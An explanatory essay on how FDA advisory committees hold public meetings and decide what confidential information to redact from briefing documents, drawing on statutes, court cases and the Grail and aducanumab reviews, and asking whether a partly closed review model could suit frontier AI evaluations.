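# Public Hearings and Confidential Information in FDA Advisory Review, and Their Possible Use for Frontier AI

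## How an FDA advisory committee works and why it meets in public

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether new drugs, vaccines and medical devices may be sold in the United States. Its own staff do most of that work. For some products and some broader scientific questions, the agency also consults an advisory committee, a group of outside experts that meets under federal open-meeting law. The committee hears from the sponsor (the company whose product is under review), FDA's own reviewers and members of the public. It then discusses the evidence and often votes, though the vote does not bind the agency. FDA has 33 of these committees, but it usually gives the total as 50 because it counts each of the medical device committee's 18 panels separately.

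### One meeting day

On September 23, 2026, one of FDA's device panels met to consider Galleri, a blood test from Grail that looks for signs of up to 50 cancers in people aged 50 and over. FDA's announcement, *Molecular and Clinical Genetics Panel of the Medical Devices Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026), scheduled the meeting from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. at the agency's campus in Silver Spring, Maryland, with the whole session open to the public and webcast live. FDA also opened a docket, a public file for written comments. Comments received by September 8 would go to the panel, and those received in the following week would go only to FDA.

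Grail based its case on two trials, one with more than 140,000 patients in the UK's National Health Service and one with more than 35,000 in North America. According to WVIA's *FDA advisory panel recommends a first* (2026), the British trial missed its main goal of reducing the combined number of stage III and IV cancers. Grail has since pointed to a fall in stage IV diagnoses taken alone. FDA asked the panel whether the data showed that the test finds cancers reliably and early enough for the company to make those claims in its marketing. It also asked for advice on the harm from false results and on what warnings the company should have to print.

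Patients and doctors told the panel that the test had caught cancers before symptoms appeared. But Phil Castle, who directs cancer prevention at the National Cancer Institute, argued that the data were premature and that a negative result could falsely reassure people.

Boston 25 News' *FDA panel endorses blood cancer test from Grail* (2026) reports that the panel first voted that the test appears safe and effective, then favored approval by 7 to 2, with one abstention. One member who voted yes, Victor van Berkel, called his vote "a hopeful rather than an accurate one" and asked for more research. The panel also advised FDA that the marketing should tell people to keep up their routine screening and should avoid the phrase "early detection". Nobody at the meeting indicated when the agency would decide.

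Some meetings don't review a specific product. In November 2023, the same panel met to advise FDA on how companies should design and study multi-cancer tests in general, according to the agenda in FDA's *Molecular and Clinical Genetics Panel of the Medical Devices Advisory Committee* (2023). FDA wanted the advice for its future regulation of such tests. The panel voted on one nearly three years later.

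### Who sits on a committee and who runs it

Under FDA's rules for its committees, Part 14 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), the voting members of a technical committee must have expertise in its subject, and they serve as individuals even if an organization nominated them. In practice, they are mostly physicians who do research, statisticians, engineers, chemists and biologists. Consumer groups normally choose one nonvoting representative and industry groups choose another, and neither needs technical training. Some consumer representatives do have a vote, according to the law firm Akin's *FDA Seeks To Recruit Scientific Expertise And Consumer Voices To Advisory Committees* (2026). Depending on the topic, FDA also adds a patient representative who has experience of the disease or treatment.

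FDA gives the usual size of a committee as nine standing members on one page and as 10 to 15 elsewhere. The number also varies by meeting, because the agency brings in temporary voting members when the standing ones lack the right expertise. Most members are "special government employees", outsiders who become federal staff for the days they serve. This status makes them subject to federal conflict-of-interest law. According to FDA's *Questions and Answers Regarding Advisory Committee Membership*, they serve terms of up to four years, attend one to four meetings a year, and receive travel costs and pay for each meeting day. Anyone may nominate themselves or someone else, and at the end of September 2026 FDA (2026) announced a nationwide drive for new members.

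Part 14 requires a membership "balanced fairly in terms of the points of view represented", but it does not require proportional representation. The Commissioner, who heads FDA, can remove a member for good cause, such as missing too many meetings or having a demonstrated bias that interferes with objective advice.

Some matters go to a committee because a statute or regulation requires it. Otherwise, a hearing takes place when the Commissioner concludes that it would be in the public interest, according to *Scope* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations. In practice, the director of the FDA division reviewing the product usually decides. Because of this discretion, a sponsor's critics cannot count on a public hearing, however contested the product. The drug-safety newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills counted 38 committee meetings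 in 2024 and only 11 between January and November 6, 2025.

Two people run the meeting. The chair, usually a member of the committee, presides, keeps the discussion to the agenda and sees that both the sponsor and FDA's reviewers get a fair chance to present. The designated federal officer is an FDA employee, and has more power than the title suggests. Under the eCFR's *Meetings of an advisory committee*, no committee may meet unless this officer (or an alternate) has called or approved the meeting, has approved the agenda and is present. The officer also:

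- receives written submissions from the public, which may not go straight to members;
- decides before the meeting how long each registered speaker gets;
- prepares the minutes;
- can adjourn the meeting in the public interest.

A majority of the voting members makes a quorum, and a majority of those present decides a question. A member who disagrees may file a separate report. Members can also ask for material they think is necessary for an independent judgment, such as the raw data behind a summary, and FDA must provide any that it has. This is an important protection because FDA otherwise controls much of what shapes the advice. It picks most of the advisers, approves the agenda and poses the questions.

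After a committee has considered a matter, the FDA Commissioner has "sole discretion" over what to do about it, according to FindLaw's copy of the rule, *Purpose of proceedings before an advisory committee*. FDA says it generally follows the committees' recommendations but is not legally required to.

### The laws behind the open meeting

The duty to meet in public comes from the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA), which covers advisory bodies across the executive branch. The act opens with a finding, reprinted in EPIC's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act* (2008), that such groups are "frequently a useful and beneficial means" of getting expert advice and diverse opinions. But the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees* traces the law to a perception that some committees duplicated one another, worked inefficiently and lacked adequate oversight. Open meetings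 most directly address the lack of oversight, because when outsiders advise officials in private, nobody else can check who spoke, what evidence they relied on or whose interests they had in mind.

FACA therefore starts from the rule that each committee meeting "shall be open to the public" (United States Code, *Advisory committee procedures*, 2022). Agencies must announce meetings in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, unless the President decides otherwise for reasons of national security. Interested people may attend, appear before the committee or file statements, subject to reasonable rules. *Strengthening advisory committees for public health*, from the consumer advocacy group CSPI, lists the other main duties: 15 days' notice, public access to minutes and transcripts, balanced membership, a charter that the agency generally renews every two years, and a designated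 federal officer.

The act does not cover every exchange between an agency and an expert, so an agency would have several lawful ways to get expert help without a public meeting. According to Marchsteiner's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, the act generally applies to committees that the President or an agency sets up or uses and that have at least one member from outside the federal workforce. FDA's rules exclude committees made up entirely of full-time federal employees, consulting firms that FDA hires, and groups that meet once on a matter of current interest without much special preparation. They also exclude committees that FDA did not set up and that supply only information, without advice or opinions.

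Public access to committee papers under FACA is governed by another statute, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which opens federal records to anyone who asks, subject to a list of exemptions. Counsel Stack's *Advisory committee procedures* states that the public may inspect a committee's records, reports, transcripts and minutes "subject to section 552", the US Code section containing FOIA. At FDA, the exempt material is often a trade secret (roughly, a valuable formula or process for making a product) or confidential commercial information (other business information that its owner keeps private). FDA must keep both out of the public copies of the briefing documents, the written material that the agency and the sponsor give the committee before a meeting. FDA generally posts the public copies at least two business days before the meeting.

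FOIA deals with documents. For the spoken part of a meeting, FACA borrows a list of grounds from the Government in the Sunshine Act, at 5 U.S.C. 552b(c). An agency head who wants to close part of a committee meeting must find that the part fits this list, and must put the decision and the reasons in writing, as PolicyRisk's *Title 5, Government Organization and Employees* summarizes the requirement. An FDA notice in the Federal Register (1995) puts the grounds that matter to the agency in plain words:

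- trade secrets;
- privileged or confidential commercial or financial information;
- personal information whose release would clearly invade someone's privacy without good reason;
- investigative files for law enforcement;
- information whose early release would seriously frustrate something the agency proposes to do.

The notice lists five grounds and describes others as "not generally relevant to FDA matters". None of the five concerns information that would be dangerous if made public.

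Part 14, which dates from 1979, sets out the procedures for carrying out these statutes. It also lets anyone who thinks that FDA or a committee has broken the rules petition the agency. The petition can be oral if the problem arises on the day of the meeting, for instance when FDA announces only that morning that it will close part of the meeting.

### The four parts of a meeting

Part 14 divides a meeting into four portions. The descriptions below follow FindLaw's *Portions of advisory committee meetings*, a copy of the rule current to January 2025, except for the length of the hearing, which comes from the Code of Federal Regulations.

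| Portion | Open or closed | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Open public hearing | Open | Interested people present information or views, in person or in writing. It lasts at least an hour unless the speakers finish sooner. |
| Open committee discussion | Open | The committee discusses the matter before it. The public may watch but may speak only with the chair's consent. |
| Closed presentation of data | Closed | The committee receives information that the law forbids FDA to disclose. |
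| Closed committee deliberations | Closed | The committee deliberates in private, which it may do only after the Commissioner has made a formal determination. |

Only the open public hearing is compulsory. The other portions depend on the meeting's business, but no meeting may be entirely closed. FDA reserves the public hearing for people other than the sponsor under review, who presents at a separate point on the agenda. A two-day meeting on heart drugs in January 1996, announced in the same Federal Register notices, had a public hearing from 8:30 to 9:30 on the first morning, open discussion for the rest of the time, and no closed session.

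Someone who presents confidential information in a closed portion of a meeting must also summarize it in an open portion if the summary can lawfully be made public. A committee that closes part of a meeting to protect a secret manufacturing process, for example, can still hear the results of a clinical trial in public. Even after hearing confidential data in private, committees ordinarily work out their advice in public, unless the subject of that advice independently justifies closing the meeting. FDA must make and keep a transcript or recording of any closed portion, but it holds that record in confidence.

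### The question for AI

FDA designed this procedure for medical products, where the confidential information is usually commercial. A similar problem arises with frontier models, the AI models at or near the most capable yet built. Their developers test whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer systems, and they publish some of the results in a system card, a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The full results can contain hazardous details, such as test tasks or model answers that would themselves help someone cause serious harm.

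Leaks of trade secrets and leaks of hazardous information hurt different people. A company that loses a trade secret loses money, and it can choose to publish the secret. A developer's consent doesn't make it safe to release a working recipe for a pathogen, because the people at risk are strangers who have no say. Yet outside experts who see only a developer's summary have to trust what they are supposed to check. Could a partly closed review let them examine the hazardous details and still show everyone else enough to judge whether the examination was serious?

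## Deciding what to withhold and publishing the briefing documents

Before an advisory committee meets, FDA has to decide which parts of the briefing documents the public may read. The sponsor proposes deletions from its own briefing document, and FDA accepts or rejects them under legal tests that the courts and Congress have changed several times since the 1970s. These documents are often the first detailed account of the evidence that outsiders see, so the deletions matter to anyone who wants to challenge the sponsor.

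### Trade secrets and confidential commercial information

FOIA's Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. FDA defines both categories in section 20.61 of its disclosure rules, reproduced in eCFR's *Public Information* (1977). A trade secret is a commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that a company uses to make or process goods, and that results from innovation or substantial effort. It must relate directly to the productive process. Confidential commercial information is valuable business data "of a type customarily held in strict confidence". The temperature at which a factory dries a tablet coating could be a trade secret, but the names of the factory's suppliers could only be confidential commercial information because they are not part of the process.

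The same rules don't require FDA to withhold a document just because a company has marked it "confidential". When a record mixes exempt and public information, FDA must delete the exempt part and release the rest, unless the two are too intertwined to separate. It must normally show how much it deleted, mark where the deletion was made if technically feasible, and note the exemption it relied on. Readers can then see how much is missing and dispute the reason for withholding it.

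FDA's definition of a trade secret used to be much broader. In 1979, the Public Citizen Health Research Group, a consumer organization, asked the agency for test data on intraocular lenses, which surgeons implant after removing cataracts. The request covered several thousand reports of adverse reactions, along with summaries and correspondence. FDA withheld many of these records as trade secrets, using a definition from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American private law. That definition covered any "compilation of information" that gave a business an advantage over competitors who lacked it. Read strictly, it would have included nearly all unpublished safety data.

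The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected the Restatement's definition of a trade secret in *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Food and Drug Administration* (1983). It found no sign that Congress had wanted such a broad meaning. It also noted that if every useful piece of business information is a trade secret, the exemption's separate category for commercial information has nothing left to cover. When the judges asked, the government's lawyer could not give an example of commercial information that would not also be a trade secret. Finally, the Restatement's definition was written with employees who leave a firm and take its secrets in mind, which is a different problem from public access to government files.

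The group still did not get most of the documents it had requested, because the court agreed that they contained confidential commercial information. The court sent the case back for a closer look at some of the rest. But companies could no longer keep safety data secret simply by calling them trade secrets. They had to show that the data were confidential, which at the time meant showing that release would hurt the company. The Department of Justice called the ruling a "sharp departure" from what courts had almost universally accepted. The definition of a trade secret now in section 20.61 closely follows the court's wording.

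The case also addressed how to inform the public when the evidence itself has to stay secret. Congress had recognized in 1976 that FDA would base some decisions about high-risk devices on trade secrets, so it required the agency to publish a detailed summary of the safety and effectiveness information behind those decisions. The lens manufacturers argued that the underlying data must be secret until FDA published its summary. The court disagreed, reasoning that the summary guarantees the public some information even when the data are secret, and gives companies no extra reason to withhold data that aren't secret.

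### From competitive harm to customary privacy

For commercial information, courts long relied on *National Parks*, a 1974 decision by the same appeals court that typically let an agency withhold a company's information only if release would cause the company "substantial competitive harm". The Supreme Court abandoned this test in 2019, in a case about how much individual grocery stores took in from food stamps.

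The Department of Justice's summary of *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) sets out the new test, under which information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The majority did not decide whether the assurance is essential. It found no "substantial competitive harm" requirement in the dictionaries or early cases it used to interpret the statute.

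Justice Breyer, joined by two colleagues, agreed that the old test demanded too much, but he would still have required that release cause genuine harm to the owner's economic or business interests. Otherwise, he argued, the public would lose access to a record whenever a business and the government both wanted to keep it private. Varadarajan (2021) similarly criticizes the decision, predicting that it will greatly expand what companies can hide. The article argues that courts have replaced strict limits on what counts as secret with an inquiry into a firm's own privacy practices and preferences.

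### The harm requirement that Congress added

Congress had made withholding harder before the Supreme Court's decision. The FOIA Improvement Act of 2016 allows an agency to withhold exempt information only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. The act applies to requests made after June 30, 2016. The justices did not consider it because the food stamp request was older.

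The first appeals court to apply the new requirement to business information did so in a case about FDA. Charles Seife, a science writer and journalism professor, wanted the study reports behind Exondys 51, Sarepta's drug for a fatal muscle disease. FDA's reviewers had unanimously recommended against approval because of deficiencies in the studies, two of which used the same twelve patients. The head of the agency's drug center overrode them, and the Commissioner upheld her decision. FDA gave Seife about 45,000 pages but blacked out some material, including parts of the study reports.

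In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), FDA and Sarepta argued that Exemption 4 protects confidentiality itself. The Second Circuit reasoned that this reading would make the 2016 act meaningless, because every disclosure ends confidentiality. It held that the exemption protects the commercial or financial interests of the company that supplied the information. The agency therefore has to explain, in reasonably specific detail, how release would foreseeably harm those interests.

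Sarepta easily met this standard. One of its executives described how competitors could use the withheld details to take shortcuts in their research, design trials against Sarepta's drug and predict the company's next moves. Seife's own expert, the former FDA official Peter Lurie, acknowledged that the study results had a "small incremental value to competitors". That hurt Seife's case because the court required some harm but no particular amount. The judges called the dispute inside FDA "concerning", but noted that FOIA has no exception for cases where disclosure would serve public health.

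The 2016 act, as the Second Circuit reads it, restores much of what Breyer wanted. To withhold information, an agency must show that it is confidential and that its release would cause the company some commercial harm, though not necessarily substantial harm. The Second Circuit's rulings bind federal courts only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, so other courts may read the act differently. Before *Seife*, a federal district court in California had treated the loss of confidentiality as enough harm.

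None of these tests depends on whether a disclosure would endanger anyone. If a document had no commercial value but would help someone injure people, FDA could not withhold it under Exemption 4. The agency would need another legal ground, such as the public-safety grounds for redaction in some newer AI laws.

### Penalties for leaks

Officials who reveal trade secrets risk prosecution. Section 331(j) of title 21 of the U.S. Code covers trade-secret methods and processes learned through FDA's regulatory powers. It forbids anyone to use them for their own advantage or to reveal them to people outside the department and the courts. Under *21 U.S.C. § 333. Penalties*, a violation can bring up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $1,000, or both. The maximum rises to three years and $10,000 for a second conviction or for intent to defraud or mislead.

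The U.S. Code's *Trade Secrets Act* (1948) protects a much wider range of information, including confidential statistical data and a company's profits and losses. A federal employee who unlawfully reveals it faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must be fired. Because most committee members are special government employees, FDA can more easily share secrets with them legally, and the penalties should apply to them too.

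These statutes punish disclosure but not excessive secrecy, so an official who is unsure about a paragraph has a personal reason to black it out.

### Sorting a drug file

FDA's *Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008), a guidance document for sponsors, explains how the agency applies the law to committee papers. The guidance is not legally binding, and it predates *Argus Leader*, the 2016 act and *Seife*. It treats certain types of information as public unless the sponsor shows that release would probably cause "substantial competitive harm", a test the Supreme Court has since rejected. FDA's web page for the guidance, *Preparation and Public Availability of Information Given to Advisory Committee Members* (2008), still lists it as final.

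The guidance lists information that FDA will generally publish and information that it will generally withhold. FDA says neither list is exhaustive or absolute. The table groups the main entries by subject.

| Subject | Normally public | Normally withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Study results | Summaries of safety and effectiveness data and of adverse reactions; written analysis of the data | Raw data from human and other studies |
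| Study methods | Protocols or summaries of them; statistical protocols and analyses | No separate entry |
| Product design | General descriptions of how the product works, its physical characteristics and its performance | Engineering details and proprietary characteristics that are outside both the proposed labeling and the meeting's agenda |
| Manufacturing | No separate entry | Manufacturing processes, quality control, and formulation details not in the labeling |
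| Proposed labeling | Uses, dosage, warnings and precautions | No separate entry |
| Business information | Anything the sponsor has already made public | Supplier names, customer lists, production costs, inventory and product failure rates |
| Personal information | No separate entry | Anything whose release would be an unwarranted invasion of privacy |

Suppose a company has applied to sell a tablet for heart failure. Its file contains the results of a 3,000-patient trial, the plan for analyzing them, a spreadsheet with a row for each patient, and the recipe for the tablet's coating. The public version of the briefing document would normally include the results and the analysis plan but leave out the spreadsheet and the recipe.

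An outside statistician could then check whether the company followed its plan and whether its conclusions fit the summarized results. But nobody outside FDA and the committee could rerun the analysis from the patient records. The public has to rely on FDA's reviewers for that, so it is important that their findings appear in the public papers. The guidance defines raw data as a complete set of case report forms, tabulations or line listings, and it allows a summary to include examples of specific findings. The company could therefore describe one trial participant's liver failure in public without releasing everyone's records, as long as the description protected the person's privacy.

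The agenda also affects what FDA withholds. FDA will generally withhold engineering details that are outside the labeling and "not within the scope of the agenda", so if the agenda includes a question about a device's battery, FDA may publish a description of the battery. The guidance has no such exception for manufacturing information. If the main concern about the invented tablet were an impurity that entered at the factory, the committee might need a closed session to examine how it got there.

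### Why a meeting opens data that were secret before

FDA would keep much of this information confidential earlier in a drug's development. Even after a company has announced that it is seeking approval, FDA's drug regulations bar the agency from releasing the data in the application until it sends an approval letter. However, the Commissioner may disclose a summary of selected safety and effectiveness data when the public needs it to consider a specific pending issue. The regulation's example is an open session of an advisory committee.

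FDA's *Disclosure of Materials Provided to Advisory Committees* (1999) quotes this exception and commits the agency's drug center to using it for open meetings from January 2000. In it, FDA interprets FACA as requiring publication before or at the time of the meeting whenever practicable. The 2008 guidance applies the same approach to all FDA committees and allows the release of previously confidential data if they are relevant to the issues the committee will discuss.

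FDA justifies the change on the grounds that committee members often can't judge whether a drug is safe and effective without discussing the data, and that sponsors routinely discuss the data in open session. Sponsors know this in advance, and FDA warns them in the guidance that they will have difficulty claiming an exemption for anything they intend to present in public. Once a sponsor has persuaded FDA that a passage is exempt, the sponsor should not bring it up in an open session.

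A sponsor could invoke *Argus Leader* and argue that it has always kept its trial results private and that competitors would benefit from seeing them. FDA could reply that its regulations specifically allow it to release summaries for an open committee meeting. The sponsor would have a stronger case for withholding raw data or a manufacturing process, which the guidance already treats as exempt.

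Because FDA normally decides whether to hold a meeting, it also decides whether to use this exception. If the agency reviews a drug without a committee, the public may see no official summary of the data until after the decision.

### Preparing the complete and public versions

Sponsors can avoid most of the redaction process by writing a document they are willing to publish in full. They mark it as available for public release, and FDA removes only material that would invade someone's privacy. FDA does not search the document for trade secrets, so a sponsor who includes one by mistake can't count on the agency to catch it.

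A sponsor who wants to keep something from the public prepares two versions of the briefing document at the same time. The complete version goes to the committee. The public version must show exactly what the sponsor wants to delete and how much, for example with a note that the sponsor has removed two paragraphs. The sponsor also has to explain in detail why each deletion qualifies for an exemption from disclosure. FDA recommends putting the exempt information in a separate part of the document or marking it clearly.

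FDA's disclosure staff compare the two versions and the agency tells the sponsor which deletions it accepts. If they disagree, they discuss the disputed passages before FDA makes a final decision. The sponsor can't add new documents or information after that. It has four options:

- It can remove passages that FDA has refused to redact.
- If some exempt information remains, it can accept FDA's decision and submit final copies of both versions.
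- If both sides agree that nothing is exempt, it can submit a single public document.
- If it disagrees with FDA, it can ask a federal court to block the release.

The option to remove a passage can leave the committee with less information, because the sponsor can keep embarrassing material out of the public version by also taking it out of the complete version. Members can still ask FDA for relevant material that the agency holds, but only if they know that something is missing. FDA's reviewers can also describe what the sponsor removed in their own document.

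When a sponsor goes to court, FDA withholds the disputed information while the case is pending and may postpone the meeting. A company waiting for approval would usually lose sales from a delay, so it has a reason to settle. A company whose drug is already on the market and under investigation for side effects has less reason to settle, because it could keep selling the drug while the lawsuit delayed the meeting.

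FDA normally writes its own briefing document, which can also contain the sponsor's secrets. The agency sends the company a copy prepared for public release, and the company may object to the disclosures or challenge them in court. This protects the company but also gives it an early look at FDA's criticisms. Patient groups and independent scientists who plan to speak at the meeting do not get this preview.

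The completed documents go to the committee with any exempt passages identified and a written warning not to discuss those passages in open session. FDA posts the public versions of both documents at the same time. It adds a notice to the sponsor's document that the statements are the sponsor's and that FDA does not necessarily agree with them. If the sponsor's document contains promotional or misleading claims, FDA may post a correction.

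### An invented meeting, counted in business days

The guidance sets its deadlines by counting back from the meeting in days when FDA is open for business. Suppose that the committee will discuss the invented heart-failure tablet on Wednesday, April 14, 2027, and that the sponsor wants redactions. These would be the dates:

| Business days before the meeting | Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | Tuesday, January 26 | FDA tells the sponsor that the committee will consider its drug. |
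| 42 | Friday, February 12 | The sponsor submits the complete and public versions. |
| 34 | Thursday, February 25 | FDA tells the sponsor whether it agrees with the deletions. |
| 33 to 29 | February 26 to March 4 | FDA and the sponsor discuss any disagreements. |
| 28 | Friday, March 5 | FDA gives its final decision on the sponsor's document. |
| 22 | Monday, March 15 | The sponsor submits its final version or versions. |
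| 21 to 14 | March 16 to 25 | FDA sends the complete documents to the committee and a copy of its own document, prepared for public release, to the sponsor. |
| 13 to 9 | March 26 to April 1 | The sponsor may object to disclosures in FDA's document. |
| 7 | Monday, April 5 | FDA decides on those objections and submits both public versions for posting. |
| At least 2 full days | By Friday, April 9 | FDA posts the public versions. |

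The count excludes Monday, February 15, a federal holiday. FDA has to post by April 9 to leave two full business days, April 12 and 13, before the meeting.

If the sponsor had no redactions to request, it could submit its document on March 15 instead of February 12. It would have 20 more business days to write, and a better idea of what FDA wanted the committee to discuss. FDA offers the extra time to encourage fully public documents. If a sponsor misses the relevant deadline, the committee may go into the meeting without having read its document, because FDA does not intend to pass on late submissions.

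### Too little time to read

Under this timetable, committee members have the papers for at least 14 business days before the meeting, while the public may have them for only two. To finish 300 pages of briefing documents in two eight-hour days, an outside expert would have to read almost 19 pages an hour, with no time left to check the statistics, consult colleagues or write a response. A sponsor has employees and consultants who already know the data, so the short notice hinders its critics much more.

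Written comments can be due before FDA posts the briefing documents. For the Grail meeting, comments had to be in by September 8, 15 days beforehand, to reach the panel, but FDA's own timetable allowed it to post the documents as late as September 18. If it had posted them that late, anyone who met the comment deadline would have written without seeing them. When comments and speeches repeat general arguments and don't mention specific results in the documents, late posting is one possible explanation.

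FDA has a reason for keeping the process short. According to the guidance, documents prepared too far ahead, before FDA has identified all the issues, may miss some that the committee ends up discussing. But that doesn't explain the last few days of the timetable, because by day 7 FDA has settled the redactions and submitted both public versions for posting. In the invented example, FDA could post them on Tuesday, April 6, and give readers three more business days without moving any of the sponsor's deadlines.

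The two days are also only a target, and if unforeseen difficulties prevent FDA from posting in time, the guidance provides for paper copies at the meeting. For general topics that involve no company secrets, FDA tries to post earlier.

Excessive redaction is harder for readers to detect. One warning sign is a deletion with no stated exemption or no indication of its length, since FDA's rules normally require both. Another is a deletion that removes a result the committee has to vote on. *Seife* shows that companies and FDA can redact too much at first. During the case, the district court ordered Sarepta to check its deletions again for already public information, and the defendants eventually released some of the records without the redactions. The journalist who forced this review had lawyers and several years to pursue it, so the same approach would not help someone preparing for a committee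 meeting the next week.

### When FDA and the sponsor write together

The guidance assumes that FDA and the sponsor will write separate documents, so that readers can compare them. In November 2020, the agency and Biogen instead published a combined document on aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen had stopped two large trials of the same design in 2019 after an interim analysis predicted failure. After more data came in, one trial appeared to show a benefit at the high dose and the other did not. The committee had to decide how much weight to give the positive trial when the other contradicted it.

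FDA's clinical reviewers sided with Biogen in the combined document and described the positive trial as highly persuasive. But the agency's statistical reviewer, Tristan Massie, found no compelling evidence that the drug worked, in a review included in the same package. A reader who began with the main text would have seen the regulator and the company largely agreeing before reaching the strongest criticism.

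A combined document saves committee members from reading two descriptions of the same trials, and it can present the company's and FDA's differing views side by side. But it works poorly when the main disagreement is inside FDA, because the company's case appears alongside the views of one group of reviewers while the other group's objections come separately. FDA's usual notice that it does not necessarily agree with the company also makes little sense when the two have written the document together.

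In a joint staff report in December 2022, two committees of the House of Representatives concluded that FDA and Biogen had collaborated inappropriately on the briefing document and that it did not adequately represent the disagreement within the agency. FDA defended frequent contact with companies as part of its job, and its internal review had found no evidence that its dealings with Biogen before the application were improper. That defense does not answer the complaint about the document, because FDA can talk to a company as often as it needs to and still write its own account of the evidence.

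Publishing Massie's review made a difference. The committee members read it, and most were unconvinced by the positive trial. If FDA had published only the text that it and Biogen agreed on, the public could not have known that the agency's own statistician objected.

### Whether published rejection letters can replace briefing documents

FDA has also recently begun to publish its "complete response letters," which it sends to companies to explain why it has declined to approve a drug application in its current form. In July 2025, the agency released more than 200 of these letters for products that it had later approved. In September 2025, it released 89 more, including letters about products still without approval, and promised to publish future letters soon after sending them. It removes trade secrets and confidential commercial information before publishing the letters.

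Publishing the FDA's complete response letters, which explain why it did not approve an application, gives investors, doctors and patients information that companies often omit. In 2015, Lurie and several FDA colleagues compared 61 of the letters with the companies' press releases and found that the releases left out most of the agency's reasons. The letters also cover the many applications that never go to an advisory committee.

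But a letter appears after FDA has decided, too late for outsiders to influence the decision. McCaughan (2026), in *US FDA's Push For Greater Transparency*, points out that committee meetings allowed FDA to be more open about its concerns while applications were still under review. A letter gives mainly the agency's conclusions, while a briefing document also contains the sponsor's arguments and a fuller account of the data, so readers can judge whether FDA's concerns are justified.

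Publishing rejection letters would not have revealed the reviewers' dissent over Exondys 51 or aducanumab, because FDA approved both drugs over the objections of its own staff. The public learned of the statistician's objections to aducanumab before the decision because FDA had called a meeting and had to publish the committee's papers. So the letters can't make up for the recent fall in the number of meetings.

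## Running the open meeting and hearing the public

The deadline for asking to speak at the open public hearing has usually passed by the time FDA posts the briefing documents. The Federal Register notice, which appears at least 15 days before the meeting, sets that deadline and the one for written comments, gives the time of the hearing, and names a contact at FDA.

### From the notice to the microphone

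Anyone can comment in writing through the public docket. Normally, only comments that meet the first of two deadlines reach the committee, as with Grail's cancer test. A comment that misses the first deadline can still affect FDA's decision, but the committee will vote without seeing it.

People who want to be sure of a chance to speak have to register. In its guidance on the hearing, FDA (2013) asks them to describe their presentation and say how much time they want, and asks groups to explain whom they represent. FDA may turn down requests unrelated to the committee's work. If too many people apply, it can shorten everyone's time, extend the hearing, make people with similar statements share one presentation, or hold a lottery. The draw can happen quickly. In *Science Board to the Food and Drug Administration; Notice of Meeting* (2013), FDA set a Friday deadline for requests to speak and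 promised answers by the following Monday.

A lottery treats everyone who registered equally, but it can't correct an imbalance in who registered. If 40 people apply for 12 places and the sponsor recruited 30 of them, a fair draw would give that group nine places on average.

FDA usually gives each speaker 5 to 10 minutes, so the one-hour minimum has room for 6 to 12 people. Under the rule on conducting a hearing, as reproduced by FindLaw, the chair may extend the session, give a speaker extra time and call on people who never registered, but may not shorten a speaker's allotted time without that person's consent.

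The rule ordinarily puts the hearing at the start of the meeting, but FDA often schedules it after the sponsor's and the agency's presentations, which lets speakers respond to them.

Speakers have a time limit, and staff may switch off the microphone of anyone who won't stop. Only the chair and other committee members may question them. The rules of evidence don't apply. Nobody may interrupt a speaker, but other participants may rebut what the speaker has said. FDA generally webcasts the meeting, keeps speakers' written material in the permanent record, and posts a transcript about three to four weeks later. Most research on these hearings relies on the transcripts.

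### Disclosing financial ties

The chair opens the hearing by reading a statement that encourages speakers to disclose relevant financial interests, such as a company's payment for their travel or a grant to their organization. Speakers can decline and still give their comments. Committee members may not question them further about their finances, though members must report their own stocks, grants and consulting work to FDA.

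Public Citizen objected to this arrangement when FDA proposed it in 2005. In its *Letter Supporting the Strengthening of the Open Public Hearing*, the group analyzed transcripts of drug committee meetings from January 2001 to June 2003. Only 63% of speakers made any statement about conflicts of interest, and 44% of those who did had a conflict. Speakers were more likely to make a statement at meetings where the chair asked for one (72%) than where the chair did not (58%).

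The group wanted FDA to require disclosure and to let committee members ask about it. In its final guidance, FDA rejected the proposal to allow questions, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Policy On Financial Conflicts Of Public Speakers At Advisory Panels Unchanged*. The ban spares patients from being questioned about money in public. But if a speaker mentions that her charity gets "some support" from the sponsor, members can't ask how much of its budget that covers.

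### Why the sponsor can't use the public hearing

At device panel meetings, the sponsor typically gets 60 to 90 minutes for its own presentation (White, Leiter and colleagues, 2023, *Regulatory scripting*). It may not also speak in the public hearing, where it could use up the only time guaranteed to outsiders. This exclusion covers only the company whose product is under review, so its competitors may register to speak like anyone else.

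Companies can still use the hearing to their advantage. In November 2003, a generic drug manufacturer declined to take part in the formal proceedings of an anesthetics committee and then spoke in the public hearing. Public Citizen quotes Dan Roden, a consultant to the committee, who complained that the company could lecture members without letting them review its data first. More often, a sponsor pays for supportive patients to travel to the meeting. Public Citizen regards their testimony as an extension of the company's presentation, and notes that patients who had a bad experience rarely have anyone to pay for their travel.

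Sponsors also get more attention from the committee. White and colleagues studied 19 meetings on the safety of implanted devices between 2010 and 2020, with 789 speakers. After adjusting for the shorter statements at crowded meetings on women's devices, they found that speakers employed or sponsored by industry spoke about 416 more words than patients in their opening statements and had about 3.6 more exchanges with panel members. The longer statements partly reflect the agenda, but panel members chose whom to question. Patient advocates cited medical literature reviews about as often as researchers did, yet the panels engaged with them no more than with patients.

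### Who comes to speak

Matthew Abola and Vinay Prasad published an early study of the speakers in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2016. According to TechNewsLit, they read the transcripts of 28 meetings of FDA's cancer drug committee from 2009 to 2014, and left out 21 that had no public hearing or did not discuss cancer drugs. *Financial relationships between patient and consumer representatives and the health industry* (Khabsa, Semaan and colleagues, 2019), a review of such research, gives the main results. Of 103 speakers, 31 (30%) disclosed a financial tie. Eleven had received only travel money, 18 belonged to organizations with industry funding, and two had both ties. None of the speakers who opposed approval reported a tie to the sponsor.

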